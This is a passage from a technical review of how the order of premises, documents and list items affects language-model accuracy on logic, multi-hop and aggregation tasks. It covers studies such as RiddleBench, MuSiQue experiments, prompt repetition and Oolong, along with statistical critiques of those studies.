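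These differences may reflect how readily a model answers yes rather than how well it reasons, because the correct answer to every question in the three patterns is yes. On the third pattern, which chains two general statements, swapping the premises raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80%. A score of 0% means that the model answered no to all 20 questions, which looks more like a bias than 20 separate failures of reasoning. Tests of premise order need some questions whose correct answer is no to distinguish bias from poor reasoning.

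Changing the usual order of premises can also reduce some errors. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined wrong conclusions that a theory of human reasoning predicts people will draw. Reversing the order of the premises made most of the tested models significantly less likely to draw them.

### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

There is less evidence on newer models. *RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2025) tested QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length, on puzzles from mock exams for Indian government jobs. With the clues shuffled, its accuracy fell from 42.5% to 35.8% on puzzles about family relationships and from 17.7% to 14.0% on puzzles about seating arrangements.

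These drops are weak evidence, although the researchers call them significant. The set has about 140 family puzzles, so the larger drop is only nine or ten puzzles, and the model's answers vary between runs. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the same puzzles raised accuracy by 2.7 points, which also suggests that changes of a few points may be chance. The model also had at most 8,192 tokens for thinking, so it may have run out on some shuffled puzzles that it could have solved.

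Jiang and Zhai (2026) ran a larger and better controlled test in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each prompt describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people with randomly ordered statements such as "James is in front of Andrew", and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. When they reshuffled the statements, GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 93.1% to 93.2% and GPT-5's from 94.1% to 93.6%.

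Both versions were in random order, so even a model that is very sensitive to order would get about the same average score on each. The answers to individual questions are better evidence of whether order matters. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to both versions 92.6% of the time, compared with 96.4% when it received an identical prompt twice. For GPT-5, the figures were 91.1% and 93.7%. Reshuffling therefore changed only a few more answers than repeating the same prompt did. Both models answered yes or no without written reasoning.

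Unlike Chen and colleagues' proofs, the task also allows a shortcut that makes order less important. The person at the front appears in only one statement, which says they are in front of someone, so a model can answer from that statement alone without following the line.

An ordered prompt can reveal the answer. In an earlier version of the line test, the list of names happened to follow the order of the line. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% with that list and 77.3% with the names shuffled, although the statements were equally informative in both cases.

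Jiang and Zhai tested how reasoning affects GPT-5.4's accuracy when the statements are reshuffled and some are reworded ("Andrew is behind James"). Without reasoning, it scored 77.1% on the original prompts and 82.6% on the changed ones. At high reasoning effort, it scored 99.9% and 99.4%. With 2,048 people, however, it scored 94.0% on the originals and 65.0% on the changed prompts at high effort. Rewording probably explains more of that gap than order does, because the original statements were in random order too. In the tests on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, rewording every statement lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points, while reshuffling barely lowered it.

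Neither *RiddleBench* nor the line test compares forward order with shuffled order, the comparison in which Chen and colleagues found the largest differences. GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores on randomly ordered statements leave little room for an order effect on that task, but there could still be one in long proofs with distracting rules.

### Training on shuffled premises

If models rely on the order of premises because their training examples usually follow a sensible order, training on examples with shuffled premises might help. He, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, using three open models and three sets of logic problems. They trained each model either on the original problems alone or on the originals plus one shuffled copy of each. The table gives average accuracy over the three sets on test problems with the premises in their original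 order and with the premises shuffled.

| Model | Trained on originals: original / shuffled test | Trained with shuffled copies: original / shuffled test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.9% / 61.8% | 70.7% / 69.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.9% / 52.9% | 63.1% / 62.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.2% / 44.5% | 58.7% / 58.4% |

Training on shuffled copies raised accuracy by 7 to 14 points, with about the same gain on the original order as on the shuffled one. Shuffling had lowered the models' accuracy by at most two points before this training, so there was little order effect to remove. The training seems to have made the models better at these problems in general. More data doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the advantage remained when He and colleagues compared models after the same number of training steps.

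Training on shuffled copies helped all three models on all three problem sets in the main experiment, but the size of the gain is less certain. In a further test on one of the sets, the researchers varied how strongly they shuffled the copies. Mistral-7B scored 69.1% after training on copies with a tau of about −0.2, 51.0% with a tau near 0, and 69.0% with a tau of about 0.2. There is no obvious reason why a tau near 0 should give a much worse result, so results may vary widely from one training run to another.

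In another test, accuracy rose from 77.3% with one shuffled copy per problem to 83.5% with three, then fell to 77.7% with five. Reordering the steps of written solutions, while keeping every step after the ones it depends on, raised accuracy by about 2 to 3 points on average. Shuffling the premises as well made the results worse in 15 of 18 comparisons, perhaps because the models then had to match up two changed orders.

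A model given such training may still benefit from keeping track of order. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models rules such as $F(3) = 7$ and $G(7) = -2$ in 50 different orders and asked for values such as $G(F(3))$. The more accurate models had internal representations that differed more between orders, relative to how much they differed between problems. The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.86 on the easiest problems and 0.62 on those with three steps, though the second correlation was no longer clear after accounting for model size. This is only an association, but it suggests that a model may do better by tracking where each rule is than by discarding that information.

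Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, may carry over to new wording better than training on worked examples does. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B this way on original, reworded and reshuffled versions of each problem, leaving out statements about who is in front of whom. Its accuracy on those statements rose from 55.6% to 81.2% in the original version and from 53.3% to 75.1% in the changed one. Because every batch mixed the different versions, the gain can't be attributed to reshuffling alone. When the line had 256 or more people, the trained model's answers to two versions of the same problem still agreed no more often than chance.

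## The order of documents in questions that join several facts

The Red Tree prompt fails when its two documents swap places, but studies of MuSiQue, the question set it comes from, seem to disagree about how much order matters in general. Yu and colleagues found gaps of 10 to 26 points between the best and worst orders of the same documents. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2025) compared forward order with its reverse and found an average difference of less than one point in models without extra training. Both results can be right, because forward and reverse order are not necessarily the best and worst orders.

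### The best and worst orders

Yu and colleagues kept only the two, three or four documents needed to answer each MuSiQue question. For 200 questions at each number of documents, they tried every possible order, from 2 orders for two documents to 24 for four. Four small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered every version. The gap in F1 score between the best and worst orders was at least 10 points for every model, and it grew with the number of documents needed.

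For each question, the researchers ranked the orders by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, then called the top one "best" and the bottom one "worst". The best order could therefore differ between questions, and it didn't have to be the forward order. Choosing an order this way in practice would require already knowing the answer.

Ranking the orders afterwards produces a gap even if no order is better in general. Suppose each order shifts the model's confidence in the correct answer at random, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected difference between the highest and lowest of $n$ independent values is then

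| Needed documents | Orders to choose from | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $1.13\sigma$ |
| 3 | 6 | $2.53\sigma$ |
| 4 | 24 | $3.90\sigma$ |

The gap more than triples, even though a single reordering has the same effect on a four-hop question as on a two-hop one. Some of the growth that Yu and colleagues link to more complex reasoning therefore comes from the larger number of possible orders. Comparing two randomly chosen orders at every hop count would have avoided this.

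The models' answers changed with the order of the documents, but not necessarily because the models had trouble following a chain of facts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, found similar instability on Natural Questions, where one passage is enough to answer each question. They gave Llama models five retrieved passages in prompts of under 1,000 tokens, kept the passage with the answer first, and rearranged the others. The answers still varied considerably. Since these questions don't require joining facts, at least some sensitivity to order must have another cause.

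### Forward order against backward order

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of direction by putting the needed documents in forward order, in backward order, or in the dataset's original order, which follows no pattern. They used 2,417 MuSiQue questions, each placed after up to 20 documents. Eight models answered directly, with chain of thought, and after training on about 20,000 other MuSiQue questions. The researchers also trained a version of each model with two-way attention, in which every prompt token can attend to every other. The table gives accuracy in forward order minus accuracy in backward order, in points.

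| Model | Answering at once | Chain of thought | After training | After training with two-way attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.8 | −0.6 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.4 | −1.0 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.4 | −0.5 | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −1.7 | −0.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
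| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.5 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Without training, half of the models did better in backward order when they answered immediately. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. If reversing the documents changes the correctness of one answer in five, chance alone can easily produce a difference of nearly two points.

To see how this fits with the large gaps that Yu and colleagues found, let $b$ be the share of two-hop questions that a model gets right only in forward order, and $c$ the share it gets right only in backward order. Then

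$$\text{forward} - \text{backward} = b - c, \qquad \text{best} - \text{worst} = b + c$$

if "best" means the better order for each question. With $b = 6\%$ and $c = 5\%$, forward order is better by one point on average, while the best order beats the worst by 11. The two studies also used different layouts, since Yu and colleagues left out distractors and put the question first, so this may not be the whole explanation.

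Huang and colleagues' other results support the idea that the best order varies by question. They shuffled the documents 20 times for each question and measured how much attention each document received from Qwen2.5-7B while it produced its answer. Accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.7% when they kept the answer from the shuffle with the highest attention on any single document. The highest-ranked shuffles by this measure were almost twice as accurate as the lowest-ranked ones. The method works without knowing the correct answer, but it requires 20 runs per question and access to the model's attention weights. The chosen shuffles also tended to have the last needed document near the end of the prompt, so part of the gain may come from position.

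Training gave all eight models a preference for forward order, even though the order of documents in the training prompts had almost no correlation with forward order. Training improved accuracy far more than order did. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 28.6% to 58.1% with the documents in their original order, and the trained model still scored 55.7% with them in backward order.

Models may do better in forward order simply because they use late documents better. In forward order, the document with the answer comes last of the needed ones, which puts it closer to the question. This explanation is plausible because the models paid more attention to the last document than to most others, and comparing forward with backward order can't rule it out.

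On another question set, 2WikiMultihopQA, the better order depended on the model and the type of question. Llama-3.1-8B, answering immediately, did 6.6 points better in backward order on compositional questions, which ask for something like the birthplace of a film's director. With 5,234 questions, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. After training on MuSiQue, the same model did 1.4 points better in forward order. Training had a larger effect on inference questions, which combine two relationships into a third, as when a father's father is a grandfather. The trained Qwen2.5-7B did 11.9 points better on these questions in forward order.

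There is less evidence on stronger models. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, short facts from the Wikidata database. F1 scores differed by only 0.6 points out of 100 between prompts that kept the needed facts together and prompts that placed them at random. However, Canedo did not compare forward with backward order, and 46 of the 125 questions needed only one hop. Another 43 needed three or more hops, but the prompt contained the answer for only 16 of these, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect on long chains.

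### Changing which tokens can draw on which

If causal attention is why models do better with documents in forward order, models without causal attention should do no better in that order. Huang and colleagues tested this with Flan-T5, an older family of models with two-way attention. Four of the five sizes still scored about 3.5 to 4.6 points higher in forward order than in backward order, and the fifth showed no clear difference. Two T0 models, which also have two-way attention, did no better in forward order. T0's training data is a subset of Flan-T5's, so the researchers concluded that Flan-T5 does better in forward order because of its training data.

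The three-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 was also more accurate than all eight newer models when they had no extra training. It scored 47.3%, while the best of them, Llama-3.1-8B with chain of thought, scored 44.6%. This doesn't prove that two-way attention is better for such questions, because the two families had different training. After training on MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than the largest Flan-T5.

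The versions trained with two-way attention are a better test because the model and training questions stay the same. The researchers let each token in the prompt attend to the whole prompt, while each token of the answer still attended only to what came before it. This raised accuracy by 0.5 to 7.8 points compared with ordinary training. It also reduced the preference for forward order in all eight models, from an average of 4.3 points to 1.6. Causal attention therefore seems to explain much of the preference that training creates, though probably not all of it.

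Vajda (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, went further by using two-way attention and restarting the position numbers in each piece of text. In that design, the order of the pieces can't affect the output. Both methods need access to the model's internals and some retraining, so people who use a commercial model through its public interface can't apply them.

### Removing or separating the needed documents

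A model that ignores one of the needed documents can't be using its place in the chain. To find out how often this happens, Huang and colleagues removed the document for the first hop. They also asked the model the first hop's question without any documents, to check whether it already knew the answer. These are Qwen2.5-7B's results on two-hop questions for which it didn't:

| Condition | All documents | First document removed |
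|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| Chain of thought | 40.3% | 14.8% |
| After training | 63.9% | 36.2% |
| After training with two-way attention | 70.9% | 37.7% |

The model kept four-fifths of its accuracy without the first document when it answered immediately, so it must have found many of its answers by a shortcut. It relied on the first document much more with chain of thought or training, which may be one reason why order affected this model more in those conditions (by about 4 points, compared with 2.5 when it answered immediately).

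On longer questions, removing the first document often made no difference. The trained model scored 56.2% on four-hop questions with all the documents and 57.2% without the first. MuSiQue's designers tried to prevent shortcuts, but its four-hop questions evidently still allow many. Average results on such questions probably understate how much order matters to a model that follows every step.

Huang and colleagues also varied the distance between the needed documents by putting zero to five distractors in each gap. They kept the needed documents in forward order, with the last one at the end of the prompt. Accuracy generally fell as the gaps grew, but much less for the trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B than for the untrained one. In a four-hop question with 20 documents, the needed ones occupy places 17 to 20 without gaps, and places 2, 8, 14 and 20 with five distractors in each gap. Widening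 the gaps therefore also moves all but the last needed document away from the end of the prompt, so the test can't separate the two effects.

### Two documents in different languages

In 2026, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* found that reversing the order of the documents lowered accuracy more consistently. The researchers translated two-hop questions and their documents into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, then mixed the languages. They first dropped any question the models could answer without both documents, which removes the shortcuts that complicate Huang and colleagues' results. They also put the question both before and after the documents.

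Google's Gemma-3-27B did worse when the document for the second hop came first. This held for every question language, whether the distractors between the documents were related or unrelated.

However, the researchers tested order only on questions where the model had given the right final answer but failed a separate question about the first hop. Selecting questions the model had answered correctly can make any later change look harmful. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right in each order, independently. Among the questions it got right in forward order, it scores 100% in that order and only 60% in the other, although neither order is better. Adding distractors changes the forward prompts too, which makes the comparison fairer, but the forward prompts still resemble the originals more closely than the reversed ones do. A test on all the questions would show how large the effect is.

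When the documents and the question were in different languages, up to a third of Gemma's correct final answers came with a wrong answer about the first hop. Even so, removing parts of the first document made the correct final answer less likely, so Gemma apparently used information from that document that it couldn't state when asked directly.

The language of the second document mattered more than that of the first. Gemma's average F1 score was 44.9 when everything was in one language, 45.2 when only the first document was in another language, and 42.1 when only the second was. The second document contains the answer, so when it is in another language, a model may have to translate as well as reason.

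The model also sometimes answered both hops correctly as separate questions but answered the combined question incorrectly. On these questions, asking about each hop in turn and then giving the model its own answers raised the average F1 score from 7.2 to 39.8. The researchers had selected these questions because the model had failed them, so some improvement was likely with any new prompt. They also took the separate questions from the dataset, whereas a real system would have to write them itself.

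### Why repeating the documents provides every order

Yu and colleagues proposed giving the model the documents more than once, a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know the right order. In the failing Red Tree prompt, the film's document comes before the book's. With two copies, the sequence is film, book, film, book. The book's document now comes before the second copy of the film's, so the model can use the sentence that names Tan as the author when it processes that copy.

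They proved that $k$ copies of a prompt with $k$ needed documents contain those documents in every possible order. You can find any order by taking its first document from the first copy, its second from the second copy, and so on. This works because every copy contains all the documents and comes after the previous copy. Everything else in the copies counts as distractors.

Many orders need fewer copies. Suppose the prompt gives the documents as 1, 2, 3. To read them as 2, 3, 1, take 2 and 3 from the first copy and 1 from the second. To read them as 3, 2, 1, take one document from each of three copies, because 2 comes before 3 in every copy and 1 comes before 2. In general, a new copy is necessary only when the next document stands earlier in the list than the one before it:

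$$\text{copies needed} = 1 + \text{number of steps backward}$$

This gives the number of orders that a repeated prompt contains:

| Needed documents | Possible orders | In one copy | In two copies | In three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 1 | 12 | 23 |

Two copies are therefore always enough for a two-hop question. For a chain of four documents, they are enough for half of the possible orders. With two copies, any two neighbouring steps in a chain of any length appear in forward order at least once.

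The proof covers only what the prompt contains, and a model may not benefit from the good orders in it. A prompt that contains every good order also contains every bad one, along with extra copies of the distractors. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether repetition helps.

### What repetition gained and lost

Yu and colleagues tested five models with one, two and three copies of the question and all its documents, including distractors. In the main version, the extra copies were placed in the model's own reply, after a sentence saying that the model would reconsider the question and documents. The table gives F1 scores for each number of copies.

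| Model | Bridge-comparison questions (2WikiMultihopQA) | Bridge questions (HotpotQA) | Comparison questions (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.9 / 65.1 / 68.2 | 61.2 / 66.8 / 70.5 | 49.3 / 46.9 / 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.4 / 29.1 / 28.7 | 41.1 / 45.8 / 54.5 | 34.4 / 30.4 / 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 / 64.5 / 68.0 | 61.7 / 70.3 / 71.6 | 62.0 / 67.0 / 63.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35.2 / 36.7 / 23.0 | 44.2 / 49.7 / 59.1 | 26.4 / 23.3 / 41.4 |
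| GPT-4o-mini | 61.0 / 67.0 / 68.8 | 68.7 / 72.7 / 74.1 | 66.9 / 64.7 / 66.5 |

A bridge-comparison question might ask which of two films has the older director. It needs four documents, which form two separate chains from a film to its director. If the documents are in random order, the film comes before its director in both chains in only a quarter of prompts. If the prompt contains the documents twice, a model can always follow both chains in order, because it can take the films from the first copy and the directors from the second. This fits the results for Llama and Qwen, which gained 25 to 30 points from the second copy and only about 3 from the third.

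Every model also did better on bridge questions, in which one document leads to the other. Comparison questions have no forward order, and four of the five models did slightly worse on them with two copies. Both results are what we'd expect if repetition works by correcting the order. But a third copy raised Phi's score on comparison questions from 23.3 to 41.4 and Mistral's from 30.4 to 42.5, and order can't explain those gains.

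Some of the largest changes may have more to do with the form of the answers than with the order of the documents. Bridge-comparison questions usually have two possible answers, so picking one at random would score around 50. Llama's 34.9 with one copy and Phi's 23.0 with three are far below that, which suggests the models often gave neither answer. When Yu and colleagues moved the second copy from the model's reply to the user's message, Phi's score rose from 36.7 to 54.4, although the documents and their order were the same.

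The position of the question is another possible cause. With one copy, the question came only before the documents, but with two it also came after the first set, so the models could read the second set having already read the question and all the facts. Ok and Lee found that models tend to do worse when the question comes only before a passage, so moving or repeating the question alone might have produced part of the gain. Yu and colleagues did not test that.

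They did check whether repetition helped most when the order was bad, by trying all 120 orders of five documents per question and ranking the orders by the probability of the correct answer, as before. The worst orders gained the most from repetition, and Mistral and Phi did slightly worse with repetition when the order was already among the best. The researchers take this as evidence that repetition corrects the order. But almost any change to a prompt would tend to produce this pattern, because orders that rank very high or low partly by luck usually score closer to the average when tested again.

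A test with artificial lists gives clearer evidence because the models could not answer from memory and every prompt gave the facts in backward order. For example, a prompt might state that 381 comes immediately before 512 in a list and, further down, that 512 comes immediately before 1021. The question asks for the first number in the list that contains 1021, so a model has to use the second statement before the first. With ten such lists in the prompt, the five models scored between 0% and 60% when the statements appeared once, and repeating them raised accuracy by 30 to 70 points. The researchers did not run the same test in forward order, so the results don't show how much of the initial failure was due to order.

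On the ten-list prompts, Qwen's accuracy rose at first and then fell as the researchers increased the number of extra copies to ten. The decline was smaller with fewer lists and disappeared with only one. Repeating the needed facts therefore seems harmless, but repeating distractors eventually does more harm than good.

Repetition still helped when the models searched for their own documents. With 100 documents retrieved for each MuSiQue question, including the documents twice raised Llama's F1 score from 12.9 to 17.0 on two-hop questions and from 6.7 to 9.1 on four-hop ones. The low scores suggest that retrieval failures and the many distractors mattered more than order.

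Chain-of-thought reasoning reduced the benefit of a second copy for GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model. Reasoning alone raised its score on bridge-comparison questions from 61.0 to 88.5, and adding a second copy did not change that score. When Llama used reasoning, a second copy still raised its score from 42.2 to 77.6. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) likewise found that repeating a whole prompt mainly helps models that answer without reasoning first.

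Repeating everything doubles the length of the input, which takes a lot of computation when documents are long. *PARTREP* (2026) tested repeating only selected parts of the prompt, which takes less. For Qwen2.5-3B, this came close to the average gain from full repetition, about 1.6 points, and improved results on two sets of exam questions where full repetition had lowered them.

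## Questions whose answer depends on every item

An aggregation question depends on every item in the prompt, whereas a multi-hop question depends on only a few facts. To count the positive reviews among 2,000, a model has to judge every one, because any review it skips could change the total. The correct total is the same in any order, so if a model gives different answers when the reviews are rearranged, at least one of those answers is wrong.

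A model can miss more items and still answer correctly when the question is which label is more common. With 1,100 positive reviews and 900 negative ones, it could overlook any 199 reviews and still find the right majority. If it used only 200 reviews picked at random, it would still be correct about 92% of the time. But if the reviews are sorted by label, the first 200 all have the same label, so they don't show which label is more common overall.

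### Two thousand items in seven arrangements

In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (October 2026), Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados tested fifteen models on majority questions of this kind. In five separate labelling tasks, models had to decide whether the answers to 2,000 school mathematics problems were more often odd or even, whether short texts more often named a person or a place, whether tweets more often contained the word "the" once or several times, whether phrases from film reviews were mostly positive or negative, and whether "java" more often meant the island or the programming language.

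Every prompt had 1,100 items with one label and 900 with the other. The researchers used only items that two of the models had answered correctly one at a time, so the individual judgements were easy. Even a model that mislabelled one item in ten at random should have found the majority. It would be expected to give the majority label to

$$1100 \times 0.9 + 900 \times 0.1 = 1080$$

items, with a standard deviation of about 13. A wrong answer requires 1,000 or fewer, six standard deviations lower, and the chance of that is about one in a billion.

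The researchers arranged each set of items in seven ways. The last column of the table gives the answer a reader would reach from the first 200 items alone.

| Arrangement | Items in order | Answer from the first 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority first | 1,100 majority, 900 minority | Right |
| Majority last | 900 minority, 1,100 majority | Wrong |
| Majority at both ends | 550 majority, 900 minority, 550 majority | Right |
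| Majority in the middle | 450 minority, 1,100 majority, 450 minority | Wrong |
| Alternating, surplus at both ends | 100 majority, 1,800 alternating, 100 majority | Right |
| Alternating, surplus in the middle | 900 alternating, 200 majority, 900 alternating | Tie, so wrong |
| Random | Shuffled | Right about 92% of the time |

All fifteen models had a gap of at least 40 points between their best and worst arrangements. They generally did best with the majority first, and more than half did worst with it in the middle, where models also tend to miss single facts. These are the results for four models that nearly always gave a valid answer:

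| Model | Overall accuracy | Gap between best and worst arrangement | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 40 points | 19 points |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.2% | 50 points | 21 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0% | 90 points | 24 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1% | 70 points | 24 points |

A reader who stopped after 200 items would score about 64% overall in this experiment, with a gap of 100 points. Llama 4 Maverick's results are close to that. Its 61% is an average over some arrangements that it almost always gets right and others that it almost always gets wrong.

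### How much of the gap is chance

As with Yu and colleagues' document orders, picking the best and worst scores afterwards creates some gap by chance. The last column of that table estimates how much. With five tasks and two possible majority labels, there are ten runs per arrangement for each sample of items. The researchers drew three samples, which makes 30 runs (90 for the random arrangement). If a model is right with probability $p$ in every run, and the runs are independent, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of seven scores is about

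$$2.70\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{30}}$$

For $p = 0.8$, this is 20 points, and a gap of more than about 30 points would occur by chance only one time in twenty. The observed gaps are well above 30 points.

The runs are probably not independent, though. A model that wrongly reports that most answers are even in one sample may do so in all three. If the three samples always gave the same result, there would effectively be only ten runs per arrangement. The gap expected by chance at 80% accuracy would then be 34 points, close to Gemini's 40. Gemini's gap was exactly 40 points in each sample, so it is unlikely to depend on which items the researchers drew, but it may come from only a few of the tasks. The gaps of 70 and 90 points are too large to be due to chance, even with ten runs per arrangement.

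Chen and colleagues also compared arrangements without picking the best and worst afterwards. For two of the tasks, they reshuffled the items within each label 50 times, giving up to 600 runs per arrangement. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 100% when the items with the majority label came first and almost zero when they came last or in the middle.

The effect appeared even in lists of 100 items, and it generally grew as the lists became longer and the two labels more evenly balanced.

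### Why putting the majority first helped

The researchers read all 222 traces in which four reasoning models had reached a valid but wrong answer. In 72% of them, the model mainly cited consecutive items from the start, typically stopping within the first 200. Some models also sampled a few later items, but not enough to correct the conclusion drawn from the early ones.

In one trace, gpt-oss-120b went through 550 texts that named people, reached one that named a place, looked at a few more, and assumed that the remaining 1,450 all named places. It never reached the last 550, which named people and made people the majority. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled 500 items one by one, noticed that the two labels alternated, checked the last hundred, and declared a tie, missing one label's surplus of 200 in the middle. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the same alternating pattern in 40 mathematics problems and then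 checked every fiftieth one. Four checks in a row came out even, as did three neighbouring problems, which contradicts strict alternation. The model wrote "The pattern holds" and answered that there was a tie.

The models usually seem to stop early even when they answer correctly, so wrong answers alone can't show whether stopping early causes errors. An automatic count of the item numbers in all 822 valid traces found that the model mentioned fewer than a quarter of the items in 82% of them. It mentioned every item in only 30 traces, and 29 of those ended in the right answer. The count is approximate, because a number can appear in a trace for other reasons and a model may take account of items it never mentions.

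For three models answering without written reasoning, Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each item affected the choice between the two labels. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave the most weight to early items, which fits its perfect score when the majority came first. Two Gemma 4 models gave more weight to items near the end, and they did better with the majority last than in the middle. Moving important items to the front would therefore help some models and might hurt others.

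### Three prompts that did not fix it

None of three changes to the prompt, tested on three models, consistently improved accuracy, and gaps of 43 to 74 points remained. The first change added a warning that the majority can't be inferred from a subset. The second also suggested working through the items in groups and adding up the counts. In the third, the model wrote its own instructions for the task and then followed them.

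This is less surprising given that the standard prompt already told the models to classify each item and count each label. The first two changes mostly repeated an instruction that the models weren't following, and most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's traces still mentioned fewer than a quarter of the items. The suggestion to work in groups didn't divide the prompt, which still contained all 2,000 items. Instructions that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote for itself lowered its accuracy from 75.5% to 64.7%. All 270 sets asked for only the final answer and ruled out intermediate work.

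### Room for ten tokens per item

Each model could generate at most 20,000 tokens, including its reasoning. For a list of 2,000 items, that is ten tokens per item, barely enough to write a number and a label. A model that went through the list item by item was likely to run out of tokens before it answered.

MiniMax M2.7 gave no valid answer in 95% of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 89%, mostly for this reason. The main accuracy figures leave out invalid runs, so the reported gap of 100 points for MiniMax is based on about 13 answers and means very little. The researchers dropped both models from their later analyses. Other models failed for different reasons. For example, gpt-oss-120b couldn't attempt the mathematics task because the prompts were too long for its context window.

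The limit could also have caused the order effect, by forcing models to take shortcuts. To find out, Chen and colleagues raised it to 100,000 tokens for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

| Result | 20,000-token limit | 100,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a valid answer | 33.7% | 1.1% |
| Accuracy, counting invalid runs as wrong | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy among valid answers | 75.5% | 74.2% |
| Gap between best and worst arrangement | 61.7 points | 50.0 points |
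| Traces that mention every item | 18 | 117 |

Raising the limit almost eliminated invalid answers but closed less than half of the gap, so the limit was not the gap's main cause. Going through every item also protected against mistakes less than the first 30 complete traces suggested. With the higher limit, 78% of the traces that mentioned every item led to the right answer, compared with 70% of those that mentioned fewer than a quarter of the items. A model can evidently list every item and still miscount. The follow-up covers only one model, so a higher limit might help a stronger one more.

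### Accuracy as the number of items grows

In a March 2026 study, Chen and colleagues asked sixteen models for exact totals over lists of 2 to 2,000 items. Accuracy declined slowly at first, then dropped noticeably above 200 items. No model exceeded 40% with 1,000 items or more, and all were below 20% at 2,000. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, averaging 82% and 80% across all list lengths.

Some of this collapse would occur even if items were no harder to process in long lists, because each additional item adds a chance of a mistake, as each additional hop does. If a model mislabelled an average of one item per thousand, and its mistakes were independent, it would label every item correctly in 90% of lists of 100 items, 37% of lists of 1,000 and 14% of lists of 2,000. Its accuracy on exact totals would be a little higher, because opposite mistakes can cancel out. A model can therefore score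 below 20% at 2,000 items even if it labels individual items very accurately.

When the researchers had models write out every label, some runs were wrong by only a few items, but others were wrong by many more. Runs with labelling mistakes contained an average of 5.5 wrong labels for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 117 for Grok 4 Fast. Models also got totals wrong after labelling every item correctly. The 20,000-token limit applied here too, which probably made results on the longest lists look worse.

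Accuracy was more closely related to the number of items than to the length of the prompt (rank correlations of −0.61 and −0.37). Among prompts with the same number of items, length had no clear relationship with accuracy. Someone who splits a long list into batches should therefore limit both the items and the tokens in each batch. Models left items out in 171 of 4,620 runs and suggested working in batches in only 27 of those.

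Randomly reshuffling the items made little difference in the March study. Both versions were in random order, as in Jiang and Zhai's line test, so the first 200 items remained a fair sample, and the result doesn't necessarily conflict with the gaps found in October. Real lists are often sorted by date, customer or product, and if the labels vary with these, the first items can be as misleading as in the October experiment.

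Questions about business documents show a similar decline. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports one of the few tests that compare aggregation questions, such as totals, with ordinary lookups. Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy on aggregation questions fell from 92.6% at 32,000 tokens to 59.6% at 200,000, and these questions were consistently harder than extracting a fact from one document.

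### The Oolong benchmark

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, built the most widely used test of aggregation. Its synthetic half consists of long lists of short texts, such as news items and app reviews, each with a date and a user number. The questions concern the labels that a reader would give them. An example printed in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) gives 3,182 general-knowledge questions and asks whether more of them call for a description or for a number. Harder questions cover only certain users, or compare the labels before and after a date. These are some models' scores out of 100:

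| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Part of the decline comes from the scoring. On questions that ask for a number, an answer that is off by $d$ earns $0.75^d$ points. The same 1% overcount therefore earns 0.75 points if the true count is 100 but only 0.06 if it is 1,000.

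Errors in labelling individual items explain little of the loss in accuracy. When Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label beside every item, four models gained between 0.8 and 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger in longer prompts. The main difficulty is picking out the relevant items and adding them up.

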